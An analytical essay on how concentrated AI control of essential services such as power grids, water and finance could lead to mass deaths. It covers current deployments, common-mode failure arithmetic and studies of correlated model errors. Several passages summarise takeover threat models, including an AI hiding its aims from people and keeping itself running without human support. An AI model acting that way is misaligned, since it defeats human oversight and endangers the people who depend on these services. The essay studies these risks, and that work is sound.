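# How concentrated control of AI infrastructure could lead to mass deaths

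## What the claim is and what would have to happen

One claim about catastrophic risk is that very large numbers of people could die if the services that keep them alive came to depend on a single artificial intelligence (AI) system, or on a few shared ones. E. M. Forster's short story *The Machine Stops* (1909) is an early statement of the idea. Its characters live underground, where one worldwide Machine supplies air, light, food and conversation. They have abolished the respirators that once let them visit the surface, and nobody understands the Machine as a whole. The first faults are small and affect the music and the bath water. Then the Machine's repair apparatus breaks down, communications stop worldwide, the air fails, and people die in the tunnels.

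### Essential services and the system that would run them

Essential services are electricity, water, food supply, health care, communications, transport, payments and the public administration that people need to stay alive. The European Union's 2022 Critical Entities Resilience Directive defines the term somewhat more broadly, adding services that are crucial for economic activity or the environment. It defines critical infrastructure as any asset, facility, network or system that an essential service needs to run. The directive requires member states to assess how far each sector depends on the others and on organisations abroad, so regulators already treat such dependence as a risk.

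A globally integrated AI system would be an AI system, or a tightly linked set of them, that makes operating decisions for essential services in most countries. No such system exists. It would presumably rely on closed-loop control, in which automation acts on equipment without a person approving each action. In a crisis, AI mostly just helps people understand what is happening, according to *Resilience Meets Autonomy* (2026), a paper on governing AI in critical infrastructure. Open questions listed in *SoK* (2026), a survey of advanced AI in critical infrastructure, include who really holds authority when an AI-assisted service comes under stress, and under what conditions AI worsens or limits a spreading failure.

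### Three arrangements that people run together

"Dependence on AI" can mean at least three things. One is that many operators share a component. Each hospital, bank or water company keeps its own management and right to decide, but all of them build on the same model, cloud service or piece of software. This arrangement exists today. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a small number of general-purpose models, mostly from the United States and China, that underpin applications in health care, finance and education and affect billions of users. A fault in such a model can appear in every application built on it. Buying from another supplier may help less than a customer expects, because separately developed models can process information in similar ways and so share weaknesses.

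Algorithmic monoculture means that many organisations rely on the same or similar models, so their errors coincide. Common-mode failure is the failure of several services at once because they share a component or a flaw. This sharing makes simultaneous failure more likely than it would be among independent systems. The report's evidence concerns applications in general, though, and software that drafts a hospital's letters is very different from software that controls the power to its wards.

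A single controller is one person, firm, government or AI system that can decide whether and how a large number of services run, even if those services use entirely different equipment. Control is concentrated when only a few hold that authority. Bostrom (2005), in *What is a Singleton?*, described the limiting case, a world order with one decision-making agency at the top that can block any threat to its own supremacy. A democratic world republic, a dictatorship or a superintelligent machine would all qualify. Bostrom saw advantages in such an agency, chiefly that it could prevent arms races and solve other coordination problems between states.

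The drawback of a singleton is that nobody outside it remains to correct it if it governs badly. When there are many states and one adopts a ruinous policy, its rivals overtake it, its people emigrate, its neighbours intervene, or better methods reach it from abroad. Someone who controlled essential services could cut people off from what they need while holding far less power than Bostrom's singleton.

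Collective dependence can arise without a shared component or a controller. Thousands of separate AI systems from competing firms might each take over one job, until people could no longer provide for themselves without them, though nobody had chosen that result. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes a version of this driven by steady competitive pressure to replace people with machines that do the work better, without any AI making a coordinated bid for power.

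The distinction matters because a remedy for one arrangement may not help with another. Splitting a dominant supplier into five would reduce exposure to a shared flaw but do nothing for a town whose last water engineers retired ten years ago. Breaking up control also does not make a system safe by itself. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026), a long analysis of how AI-related failures might reach civilisational scale, observes that concentrated access gives a few organisations disproportionate authority, while wide access raises doubts about whether anyone can monitor powerful capabilities. It treats neither pattern as automatically safe or catastrophic.

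### The chain from concentration to deaths

Whatever the arrangement, a pathway from it to mass deaths has to complete six steps:

1. Concentration: essential services come to depend on a shared component, a single controller, or a body of AI systems that people cannot do without.
2. Trigger: an error, an attack, a deliberate decision or slow drift sets the harm going.
3. Loss or withdrawal of services: the services stop working, or they go on working and somebody denies them to part of the population.
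4. Failure of fallback: people cannot run the service by hand or replace it in time. Manual fallback means the staff, skills, equipment and procedures needed to run a service without the automated system.
5. Deaths: researchers usually count these as excess deaths, that is, deaths above the number expected for the same place and period without the event.
6. Failure of recovery: services stay down, and the deaths continue.

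Some people would die even if recovery came quickly. The length of the interruption does much to decide whether the toll stays small.

The triggers correspond roughly to the four sources of risk in *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023): malicious use, accidents inside organisations, competitive races that push firms and governments to deploy unsafe systems or hand over control to AI, and "rogue" AIs that their makers can no longer control. Attacks and most deliberate decisions to harm people fall under malicious use, and errors fall under accidents. Slow drift could come from competition or from a change in an AI system's goals.

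The trigger for a collapse need not be large. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) contrasts a decisive pathway, in which one abrupt event does the damage, with an accumulative one, in which smaller disruptions wear down a society's resilience until a modest shock causes a collapse. If the accumulative account is right, investigating only the final shock would miss most of the cause. Kasirzadeh offers it as a hypothesis, and no collapse on that scale has happened to test it against.

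Fallbacks can be weaker than they look. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that spare capacity, alternative suppliers and emergency procedures interrupt a failure only if they still work under the conditions that caused it. Three backup plans that depend on the same telephone network could all fail if that network does. Similarly, a person supervising an automated system controls it only if they have usable evidence, time to weigh it, the authority to step in and some means of changing the outcome. A fallback can also disappear long before anyone needs it, as the respirators do in Forster's story.

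The probability of the whole chain is the product of the probabilities of its six steps, each assuming the earlier steps have happened. As an illustration, if each probability were 90 per cent, the chain would complete about 53 per cent of the time. At 50 per cent each, it would complete less than 2 per cent of the time. A persuasive argument for one step, such as the eventual failure of a widely used model, therefore does little to show that mass deaths are likely. Sienicki and Sienicki ask for a separate empirical or theoretical argument for each transition.

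The same arithmetic can also give a figure that is far too low if it treats the six steps as independent, because one cause may bring about several of them together. For example, a power failure that also cuts off the repair crews' phones makes recovery much more likely to fail.

Three arguments in the literature on AI risk enter this chain at different places:

- Cascading failure usually starts from an error or an attack and explains how the loss of services spreads. A cascade is one service's failure causing another's, which may cause further failures. Whether it grows or dies out depends on the branching ratio, the average number of further failures that each failure directly causes.
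- The argument from concentration of control enters at the trigger, with a decision by the few who are in charge. The services may be in perfect working order.
- Gradual disempowerment enters earliest, while dependence is still building up. It is the argument that people lose influence over economy, culture and state step by step as AI replaces their labour and judgement. In the stage that Kulveit and colleagues call absolute disempowerment, people struggle to secure even basic needs.

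### From thousands of deaths to extinction

"Mass deaths" covers outcomes of very different sizes, and an argument that supports a small one may give no support to a larger one.

| Outcome | What has to be true |
|---|---|
| Thousands of deaths | A vital service fails, and fallback fails for long enough to kill |
| Millions of deaths | The failure is so wide or so long that outside help and repairs come too late |
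| Collapse of civilisation | Survivors lose, for a long time, the capacity to run the institutions and industries that sustain modern life |
| Extinction | Something kills everyone, including people who never relied on the failed services |

*Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction* (Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg, 2020) explains why the steps are separate. A danger has to start, reach global scale and then reach everyone, and a different kind of defence works against each step. Prevention can keep it from starting, response can keep it from becoming global, and the resilience of a widely dispersed population can keep it from reaching everyone. If a danger gets past one defence, the next may still stop it.

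Whether deaths number in the thousands or the millions depends largely on how widely the failure extends. After a regional failure, neighbours can send water, generators and staff, so anyone arguing that millions could die has to explain why the neighbours are in trouble too, or why their help does not arrive. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues identify three ways a harm can overwhelm the response. It may be large from the outset, it may grow enormously in a few steps (which they call leverage), or it may spread through many moderate steps. A flaw that disabled a shared component everywhere at once would be large from the outset. One order from a controller, carried out in dozens of countries, would be leverage. A failure passing from electricity to water to hospitals would spread more slowly, through many steps.

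Sienicki and Sienicki define collapse as a large and persistent decline in the organisational, technological, economic and institutional capacities that sustain global civilisation. They set no numerical threshold. A society could keep those capacities despite mass deaths. Its equipment and experts could also survive without the organisation needed to bring them together where they are needed. A society that has not recovered by a particular date may still recover later, so calling a collapse irreversible requires an explanation of what would stop the survivors from ever rebuilding.

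Extinction is even harder to establish. Sienicki and Sienicki stress that severe disruption does not show that everyone would die. Even a catastrophe that killed billions could leave survivors. People are spread across the planet and differ greatly in how much they rely on infrastructure. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues note that some go months without outside contact and some have several years' worth of stored food. Forster also allowed for survivors, since one character tells another, as the Machine fails, that people are alive on the surface.

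In Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* (2025), Michael Vermeer, a scientist at the research organisation RAND, described his team's attempt to find a complete route to human extinction by AI. The team hypothesised at the start that no one could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat, because humans are too adaptable, plentiful and dispersed. After examining nuclear war, pathogens and climate change, they concluded that extinction would be very hard to bring about, though not impossible, and that none of their scenarios could happen by accident. An AI would need to have extinction as an objective, control the physical systems that create the threat, get people to help while hiding what it was doing, and keep operating after people stopped supporting it.

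Vermeer's team did not study the loss of essential services, so their result applies to it only indirectly. The need to keep operating without people is still a problem for any argument that infrastructure could be used to cause extinction. A system that depends on a power grid, and on the people who maintain it, would probably stop working while many people were still alive. Kulveit and colleagues give a reason to leave open whether extinction is possible. AI systems that no longer needed human labour might outcompete people for land, energy and raw materials, and being scattered would protect people much less against that.

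### Endpoints that a death toll does not measure

Sienicki and Sienicki classify the worst outcomes by what people permanently lose. Human extinction means that no living *Homo sapiens* remain. Irreversible civilisational collapse means that humanity permanently loses the capacity to preserve or restore a viable civilisation, though people may survive. Permanent human disempowerment means that humanity loses meaningful influence over its future and every realistic way of regaining it, possibly while remaining materially prosperous. All three count as existential catastrophe, the usual term for human extinction or the permanent loss of humanity's long-term potential.

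A disaster that killed a billion people and left the rest free and able to rebuild would reach none of these endpoints. Permanent disempowerment could arrive with no excess deaths at all. Sienicki and Sienicki therefore keep catastrophe and endpoint apart in their accounting. Let C be a civilisation-scale catastrophe in which AI plays a part, let E be the arrival at any of the three endpoints, and let Q be the probability of avoiding all three once C has happened. Then:

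P(E) = P(C) × (1 − Q) + P(E without C)

Someone who put P(C) at 10 per cent and Q at 95 per cent would get 0.5 per cent for existential outcomes that follow a catastrophe. The total existential risk also includes P(E without C), which covers cases such as a slow loss of human influence without a disaster. Sienicki and Sienicki supply no values for these probabilities. Studies of blackouts, water failures and overloaded hospitals can inform an estimate of P(C). They are much less useful for estimating Q. Past disasters have killed enormous numbers of people without ending civilisation everywhere, but that record does not guarantee recovery from a global one.

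## Where AI already runs essential services and who supplies it

The first step of the chain, dependence on a shared component or a single controller, is the easiest to check against the present. How dangerous that dependence is depends largely on what AI does in a service. It can forecast, for example by estimating how much electricity a city will use tomorrow. It can advise, by recommending an action that a person then takes or refuses. Or it can act, by controlling equipment in a closed loop or making automatic decisions about accounts. An operator who loses a forecast can usually fall back on an older method, but one who loses the software that opens and closes the switches may be unable to keep the service running.

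In late 2026, most AI in essential services seems to forecast or advise rather than act. The clearest exceptions are in electricity and finance.

### Electricity

Electricity companies mostly use AI for prediction and planning. Wilden (2026), in *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand — from AI*, gives demand forecasting and deciding which equipment to maintain first as typical uses. Results that are uneven or impossible to audit hold back more ambitious uses. One expert in the article thought most utilities would be unable to reconstruct what an AI system had read and done, or why.

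Planning is another common use. *Machine Learning Curves* (Walton, 2026) reported in December that ERCOT, which operates most of the Texas grid, is working with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology on machine learning for new grid connections. PJM, which coordinates the grid in all or part of 13 eastern states, has a tool from Google's Tapestry project that reviews applications to connect new power plants, checking, for instance, whether an applicant has shown control of the site. *First GridAdvance Summit Explores Applying AI to the RTO* (Khan, 2026) listed other jobs that AI could do for PJM, such as scheduling outages and assessing the condition of transformers. But Khan, PJM's chief strategy officer, ruled out "autonomous operation of the grid" and wrote that the operator's discretion matters more than ever.

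The US Department of Energy's Genesis Mission funds AI tools to manage grid operations and support operators in real time, according to *AI Is Usually Cast as a Grid Burden* (Larson, 2026). These tools still only give advice, but operators have less time to question it during an emergency. Saman Zonouz, a security researcher at Georgia Tech, expects that some AI systems may eventually be able to modify grid operations. His laboratory has shown in several studies that false data can trick AI systems, according to *GT Cybersecurity Expert Helping to Chart the Future of AI* (Georgia Tech, 2026).

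AI already changes how the power grid runs in at least one Chinese county. State Grid's company in Zhejiang province is piloting an AI agent for dispatch, the work of deciding which plants run and how power flows. On 12 June 2026, solar output in Xinchang County surged and power flowed the wrong way through the local network. The agent ordered hydropower units to stop and changed the operation of five lines, which ended the reverse flow, according to Xinhua Silk Road's *State Grid Zhejiang pilots adaptive dispatch system to enhance grid regulation* (2026). The agent was trained by reinforcement learning, in which software improves its score on a task through trial and error. Local consumption of renewable power has risen by about 32 per cent from the year before, and the company plans to extend the system's use in the province. These results come from a state company through a state news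 agency, and they concern efficiency and don't show how the agent would behave in a crisis.

Xinchang is not typical of China. Across the country, AI mostly assists human decisions in dispatch, Gao Hongchao said in Dialogue Earth's *How far can AI improve China's power grid?*. Gao advises a national project on virtual power plants, which are large numbers of small devices that an operator manages together as if they were one plant. One obstacle to going further is that current law does not settle who is responsible when an AI tool makes a mistake. State Grid has spread AI across its offices much faster. By July 2025 it had deployed its own Guangming model at headquarters and in 27 provincial-level subsidiaries, according to the Chinese state broadcaster CRI (2025). The company plans to use the model in more than 600 applications, from grid operation to customer service.

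A larger example of automated control in Britain is Kraken, a software company that grew up inside the supplier Octopus Energy and controls large batteries, wind farms and solar farms. By 31 January 2025 it managed around half of the UK's battery sites, according to Kraken Technologies' *Annual Report and Consolidated Financial Statements*. It also managed 372,000 household devices, charging cars and heating homes automatically when power was cheap and clean. Kraken put the flexible capacity of its devices and large sites together at 2.7 gigawatts. Even if all of that were in Britain, it would equal only about 6 per cent of a winter peak of roughly 45 gigawatts, so Kraken is far from running the grid. But a fault that switched everything at once could still disturb the grid badly.

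AI will probably take on more of this work. Lee (2026) says in *Critical infrastructure is racing to adopt AI. Why visibility must come first* that early adopters are moving AI from supporting roles into the control loop, and that some are exploring AI agents for battery, solar and wind farms. Lee has a commercial interest in the warning as the head of Dragos, which sells cybersecurity for industrial equipment, but the Chinese and British cases fit the description.

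### Water, health care, communications and transport

Water companies can depend heavily on an AI platform that doesn't control their pumps. Portsmouth Water has moved its customer accounts onto Kraken, and Severn Trent moved 1.8 million accounts in the nine months to January 2025. If the platform failed, billing would stop but the water supply would continue.

Regulators are only starting to ask how much AI utilities use closer to physical equipment such as pumps. On 17 September 2026 the New York Public Service Commission gave electricity, gas and water utilities 60 days to describe every use of AI in their operations, an inventory it presumably did not have before. It was worried about misconfiguration, cyberattacks and brittle software, as well as a "growing dependency", according to Utility Dive's *AI in the Power Sector*.

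Hospitals use AI mainly to advise staff. Epic, whose records software many American hospitals use, has for years supplied a model that warns staff when a patient may be developing sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Staff still decide the treatment. If a hospital lost the warnings, its nurses and doctors would have to notice the signs themselves, which they can do as long as they have kept up the habit.

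Mobile networks have a longer history of automation. Self-organising network software has adjusted radio settings without human approval for more than a decade, although much of it follows fixed rules and would not count as AI today. On the customer side, the British broadband provider TalkTalk signed terms with Kraken in February 2025, so one company's platform now has customers in electricity, water and broadband.

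HSToday's *AI in Critical Infrastructure* describes how transport operators use AI to coordinate traffic and predict disruptions. Since 2023, for example, Google's Green Light project has recommended new traffic-light timings, which city engineers can accept or reject.

### Finance and public administration

Financial firms have gone further than most in letting software make decisions. About three quarters of UK financial firms were using AI by November 2024, when the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority published their third survey on it. *The AI Resilience Gap* (Shelby, 2026) reports that most of the uses in that survey involved some autonomous decision-making, but that firms described only a small fraction as fully autonomous. Firms were starting to use AI in credit decisions, transaction monitoring and trading. These figures are two years old, and the current ones are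 probably higher.

Shelby also describes a failure that measures of availability don't detect. A model that scores loan applications can keep answering every request on time while its answers get steadily worse, because the applicants have changed or the supplier has altered the model. In payments, the equivalent might be a fraud filter that gradually starts blocking honest customers.

AI is widely used in public administration but has little authority there. More than 90 per cent of US federal workers use AI or plan to, according to American Security Project's *Securing U.S. AI Infrastructure* (2026). That figure includes people who have not started, and it does not distinguish between drafting letters with a chatbot and deciding benefit claims with one. The policy behind it may matter more, since the government's AI Action Plan of July 2025 directed both federal agencies and providers of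 critical infrastructure to build AI into their daily operations.

### Carnegie's account of adoption

The broadest recent assessment for the United States is *Load-Bearing* (Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky, 2026), published by the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank. Based on a year of research, it concludes that AI is rapidly becoming integral to the core functions of the country's critical infrastructure. It describes AI as becoming essential to managing the energy grid, keeping transport safe and protecting communications networks. It also finds that adoption is outpacing the ability to guard against the risks.

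This is a stronger claim than PJM's description of its own work would support, at least for the present. The difference may be one of timing. Pendleton and colleagues compare AI with the internet. Utilities began gradually connecting their systems to it in the 1990s and have struggled with cyber threats ever since. If they adopt AI the same way, their dependence on it will be much harder to see while it is building up than afterwards. Pendleton and colleagues also expect AI to displace workers gradually, which would leave fewer people able to step in or reverse course. This affects manual fallback, the fourth step of the chain.

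Essential services and AI can depend on each other. AI needs data centres, which need power and water, and telecommunications networks carry the results. A grid operator that relied on AI in a distant data centre would therefore depend on a system that itself needs power from the grid. The data centre's backup generators would cover a short blackout but might not cover a long one. This mutual dependence is weak for now because operators such as PJM can still run the grid without AI. AI can also help people find such dependencies. The US Energy Department uses it to look for weaknesses in the grid and to model how critical systems depend on one another, according to Federal News Network's *Energy Department leans on AI to harden the grid, military installations* (2026).

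### Who supplies each layer

An AI system in a control room depends on four layers of suppliers, which provide the control software, the model, the data centre or cloud service that runs the model, and the chips inside the data centre.

Control software comes from a fairly large number of firms, many of them long-established makers of industrial equipment. Siemens Energy supplies control systems for power stations, and its representative Mark Robens argued in an interview that AI there depends on trusted control and cybersecurity (Larson, 2026, *Trusted Control Is the Foundation for AI in Power Generation*). Kraken, a newer supplier, served more than 70 million accounts worldwide by January 2026 (Spencer Jones, 2026, *Kraken gets £750 million boost to take flight*). In June it partnered with Schneider Electric, a large French equipment maker, to give utilities and local network operators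 more visibility and control over their networks (BusinessGreen, 2026, *Schneider Electric and Kraken join forces to advance grid flexibility solutions*). The market is therefore fragmented worldwide, but one supplier can still dominate a niche in one country, as Kraken does with British batteries.

The market for foundation models, the large general-purpose models that other firms build on, has fewer suppliers. *The Systemic Environmental Risks of Artificial Intelligence* (Schön, Hoffmann and Becker, 2025) reports that a few leading models and datasets dominate. The leading companies and their computing are also geographically concentrated. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, warned in August 2026 that their concentration in the United States exposes the country to supply disruptions and that one attack could affect several industries, according to SC Media's *Report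 calls for AI sector to be designated critical infrastructure* (2026).

Foundation models probably matter less to physical control than these warnings suggest. The agent in Xinchang was trained by reinforcement learning, and State Grid runs it on its own dispatching cloud. A flaw in a popular chatbot model would mainly affect customer service, office work and programming. Programming is the most worrying of these, because engineers who use a shared model to write control software could introduce its mistakes into equipment that contains no AI.

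Shelby judges that the infrastructure the models run on is even more concentrated. By industry estimates, Amazon, Microsoft and Google together received more than 60 per cent of world spending on cloud infrastructure in 2025. Smaller software companies often rent from one of the three, so two utilities with different software suppliers may rely on the same data centre without knowing it. Shelby makes the same point about banks, which cannot individually see how much of their sector relies on the same provider.

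Supply is most concentrated in chips. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes the large majority of the most advanced ones, and the Dutch firm ASML has been the only commercial supplier of the machines that print their finest features. If either company stopped production, existing chips would keep working, and the shortage would affect operators over months and years as they tried to expand or replace equipment. A cloud failure can stop a service within minutes, so the cloud is probably the more dangerous layer for sudden loss of services, although it has more suppliers. The chip makers matter more to recovery, because a country that had lost a large share of its data centres would have very few places to buy replacement chips.

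### What pulls services together and what keeps them apart

Cost is a strong reason to share a platform. Kraken says its clients save up to 33 per cent on customer service, and its contracted accounts grew by 24 per cent in nine months, to 62.7 million. A platform supplier with more customers can spread its development costs across them, so its advantage tends to grow. Origin Energy has given up its exclusive rights to Kraken's platform in Australia, according to ACCC's *Origin*, a document from the country's competition regulator. Other Australian energy suppliers could now adopt the same software.

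Competition adds to this. Lee describes boards, executives and investors pushing firms to adopt AI, which leaves less time for testing and leads to less scrutiny of new vendors. A firm that holds back has to explain why its costs are higher than its rivals'.

Physical and legal boundaries limit concentrated control. Texas runs most of its grid separately from the rest of the United States. Even within China, provinces mostly trade electricity under long contracts. Anders Hove, of the Oxford Institute for Energy Studies, told Dialogue Earth that AI could predict a shortage there and still be unable to send power promptly to the right place. Rules also differ between jurisdictions. The European Union's AI Act places special obligations on "high-risk" systems, including AI used as a safety component in water, gas or electricity supply. The UK's financial regulators have declined to write rules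 specific to AI. A provisional agreement in May 2026 delayed the main European obligations until December 2027 at the earliest, which weakens this legal limit in the meantime.

Old equipment slows the move to connected systems. Industrial control systems have taken about 30 years to move from isolated networks to connected ones, according to Lee, and plenty of machinery still in use was never designed to accept outside commands. Household devices are newer but just as fragmented. Roberts (2026) reports in *Can distributed energy work around American utilities?* that almost none of the batteries, electric cars and smart thermostats in American homes work together. This fragmentation held Octopus back in the American market, where it ran into obstacles for six years. It then got around a good part of the problem by buying Uplight, which runs customer programmes for 85 utilities.

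Governments can also keep AI under domestic control by using sovereign clouds or open-weight models. A sovereign cloud is a computing service that stays under one country's law and control. Open-weight models are models that anyone can download and run on their own machines. Both reduce a foreign supplier's power to cut a country off, but they do much less about shared flaws. If a thousand water companies each ran a private copy of the same open-weight model, no single controller could switch them all off, but they would still have the same weaknesses, so the algorithmic monoculture described earlier would remain.

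A globally integrated AI system would need to have authority over equipment, work across many services and operate in most countries. Existing deployments meet one or two of these conditions. The Xinchang agent has authority over equipment in one county. Kraken has customers in several services and many countries, but it controls mostly batteries, renewable generators and household devices. General-purpose models are used almost everywhere but operate very little machinery. On this evidence, a system that ran essential services worldwide is a long way off.

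Integration within a single country is much closer. State Grid runs the power infrastructure in 26 of mainland China's 31 provincial-level regions, according to the South China Morning Post (2026). It already uses one model across its subsidiaries. If the company let that model, or a successor, control dispatch everywhere it operates, AI under one management would be running the electricity of more than a billion people, without a merger or any new customers. The legal uncertainty that Gao describes is one of the main obstacles, and a government could remove it.

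### Gartner's forecast of a national shutdown

The consultancy Gartner (2026) predicted in February that an AI system with faulty settings will shut down a G20 country's critical infrastructure by 2028. Its analyst Wam Voster suggested that the cause might be a well-meaning engineer, a faulty update script or a misplaced decimal point. In Gartner's example, a model wrongly classifies a change in electricity demand as instability and disconnects whole regions to protect the grid.

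Gartner's announcement gives no method or probability. It also doesn't define how much would have to stop, or for how long, to count as a shutdown, so people could easily disagree in 2028 about whether the prediction had come true. Gartner sells advice and conferences on this subject. CybersecAsia notes critics' point that forecasts without a transparent method are easy for vendors to amplify, but it accepts that small configuration errors could spread quickly through automated systems.

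The example is physically plausible because automatic systems already disconnect customers to save a grid. But it requires an AI model with the authority to disconnect customers across a region, and neither PJM nor most Chinese dispatch centres have given AI that authority. Gartner's statement that modern power networks rely on AI to balance supply and demand in real time goes beyond what Khan or Gao describes. The prediction is best treated as an informed guess about a type of accident. If it came true, it would show that AI could cause one country to lose a vital service, but neighbouring countries could still help.

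## How one shared component makes many services fail together

Neighbouring countries can help after a national shutdown only if they have not shut down too. A component they all share makes it more likely that they will shut down together. Simple arithmetic shows how much this matters for any shared component, whether or not it contains AI.

### A hundred regions and one controller

Suppose each of a hundred regions has its own controller and a 1 per cent chance every year of losing control of its essential services. Suppose also that failures are independent, meaning that a failure in one region doesn't change the chance of a failure in another. On average, one region fails per year. In about 37 per cent of years none fails, and in another 37 per cent exactly one does. The chance that ten or more fail in the same year is about 1 in 13 million.

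Now suppose that all hundred regions rely on a single controller, which also has a 1 per cent chance of failing each year. The average is still one regional failure per year, because there is a one-in-a-hundred chance of losing all hundred regions. But in most years no region fails, and about once in a century all hundred fail together.

Real systems are usually partly independent and partly shared. Suppose each region has its own controller and 99 per cent of its risk is local, but the other 1 per cent comes from software that all the controllers share. All hundred regions then fail together about once in 10,000 years, which is roughly 1,300 times as likely as ten independent failures in one year. A small shared part can therefore account for nearly all the risk of a very large failure, and an inspector who only checked that every region had its own controller would miss that risk.

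| Design | Average regions lost per year | Yearly chance that ten or more fail |
|---|---|---|
| Separate controllers, 1% risk each | 1 | About 1 in 13 million |
| Separate controllers, with 1% of the risk shared | 1 | About 1 in 10,000 |
| One shared controller, 1% risk | 1 | 1 in 100 |
| One shared controller, 0.1% risk | 0.1 | 1 in 1,000 |

The last row describes a shared controller that is ten times safer than the separate ones. Average losses fall tenfold, so sharing would prevent nine deaths out of ten if each failed region suffered the same number of deaths under both designs. But each failed region could suffer more deaths under the shared controller, because all 100 regions fail together and none can get the help that 99 working regions could give to one that failed alone.

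Suppose, for illustration, that 1,000 people die in a region that gets help and 20,000 in one that doesn't. The separate controllers would then cause an average of 1,000 deaths a year. The shared controller, though ten times more reliable, would cause an average of 2,000, all of them in a disaster that happens about once in a thousand years and kills two million people.

The general condition is short. Let p be the yearly chance that a separate controller fails and q the chance that the shared one does. Let d be the deaths per region when neighbours can help, and D the deaths per region when every region fails. With N regions, the separate design costs N × p × d lives a year on average and the shared design costs N × q × D. The shared design costs more lives when:

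D / d > p / q

If a shared controller is one-tenth as likely to fail as each separate controller, the two designs have the same expected deaths when a failure without outside help kills ten times as many people per region as a failure with it. The number of regions doesn't affect this result.

Nobody has measured D/d for modern essential services. It could be below one, because a single repair to a shared controller might restore every region at once, whereas separate controllers need separate repairs. The formula also gives every death the same weight. Someone worried mainly about the collapse of civilisation would care most about the year in which all hundred regions fail, and might reject the shared controller even if it saved lives on average.

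### The theory of algorithmic monoculture

The word "monoculture" comes from farming, where a single disease can destroy a crop if every field grows the same variety. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) argues that a shared algorithm can do harm even without a shock like that disease. In its model, two firms hire from the same pool of candidates, one after the other in random order. Each firm can rank the candidates itself, with some errors, or use an algorithm that is more accurate but gives both firms the same ranking.

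If both firms use the algorithm, the second firm to hire gets the next name on a list whose mistakes have already affected the first choice. With its own ranking, it would have assessed the remaining candidates independently. Kleinberg and Raghavan proved that, under fairly mild conditions, there is a level of accuracy at which each firm gains by using the algorithm whatever the other does, yet both would be better off if neither used it.

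Later work on hiring is less pessimistic. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) calculates how much overall welfare a market can lose when firms share an algorithm, and finds no grave risk in the markets it models. Raghavan is also less worried than before. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (Hedden and Raghavan 2026) points out that if the number of jobs is fixed, the same number of people go without one whether or not firms share an algorithm.

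That defence doesn't apply to essential services. When a shared algorithm wrongly rejects an applicant, somebody else gets the job, but when a shared controller wrongly shuts a hundred pumping stations, no others open to replace them. The hiring models are therefore weak evidence either for or against sharing components in infrastructure. How often AI systems make the same mistakes matters more.

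### How often AI systems make the same mistakes

*AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh, 2026) distinguishes single-model risk, where one widely used model fails, from multi-model risk, where different models fail together because they have similar training data or designs. Buying from several suppliers protects against single-model risk but may do little about multi-model risk.

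Copies of a single model add very little independent judgement. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) measured how strongly the errors of AI forecasters correlate, on a scale where 0 means no relation and 1 means that they always err together. For copies of the same model the figure was 0.68. If N forecasters all have the same correlation ρ with one another, they are worth this many independent ones:

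N / (1 + (N − 1) × ρ)

Ten copies are therefore worth about 1.4 independent forecasters, and even a million would be worth less than 1.5. A utility that used ten copies of a model to check one another would get much less protection than it might expect.

Models from different companies also tend to make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 language models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time on average, compared with 33 per cent if they had picked at random among the three wrong answers. In another set of 349 models, whose questions mostly had ten options, the figure was 42 per cent, compared with about 13 per cent by chance. Models from the same company agreed more, and so did more accurate models, even those from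 different companies with different designs.

Kim and colleagues also simulated a job market in which each firm picks a language model at random and interviews the quarter of applicants that the model ranks highest. If the rankings were independent, about 0.3 per cent of applicants would get no interview from any of 20 firms. With real models, about 20 per cent got none, because different models often ranked the same applicants low.

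Models from different companies also tend to make similar forecasting errors. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) put 568 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus to models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google and found an average error correlation of 0.77. Part of that correlation comes from defining an error as the forecast minus the outcome, because two models that answered "50 per cent" to every question would then have perfectly correlated errors. Spiro cites typical correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters, but those come from earlier research, so the comparison is loose. The models were also already old when Spiro published.

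Some of the agreement may come from the difficulty of the questions, just as two students who have never met will probably both fail the hardest question in an exam. In *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026) reanalysed the two sources of test results that Kim and colleagues had used, adjusting for how hard each question was. Much of the excess correlation disappeared, and for some pairs of models it became slightly negative. But they measured difficulty only by how many models got a question wrong, so a blind spot shared by all the models would look the same as a hard question. They could not determine whether the questions were hard or the models shared blind spots.

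When AI controllers running essential services make the same mistake, the cause affects the remedy more than the danger. If an unusual storm is simply hard to interpret, a hundred controllers may misread it together even if they come from different suppliers. Buying a different model would not help, and the operator would need better sensors or a more cautious rule for handling strange readings. If the models share a blind spot, a different kind of method might catch the error.

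### Programs that AI writes

None of these studies tested AI that operates equipment. Studies of AI-written software come closer, because such code can end up in control systems. They draw on N-version programming, in which several teams write the same program separately and the computer takes a majority vote of their results. The vote works well only if the programs fail on different inputs.

In 1986 John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested whether separately written programs fail independently. They had 27 programmers each write a program to decide whether to launch a missile interceptor, and the programs failed together much more often than chance would predict. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with five AI coding tools running 23 models. Of 69 attempts, 48 passed a screening test, and those programs were run on a million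 random inputs. Two or more programs failed on the same input 429 times, compared with about 115 times expected if the failures had been independent.

Many of the programs made the same mistake of computing the circle through three points instead of the required smallest circle that encloses them. Of 158 pairs of faulty programs written by different tools, 87 failed on exactly the same inputs. Changing the programming language did not remove the problem either.

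Voting still helped. On average, a single program failed on 387 inputs and a group of three failed on 131. More than two thirds of the groups never failed. But the worst groups failed on 419 inputs, because a majority vote cannot correct a mistake that the majority makes.

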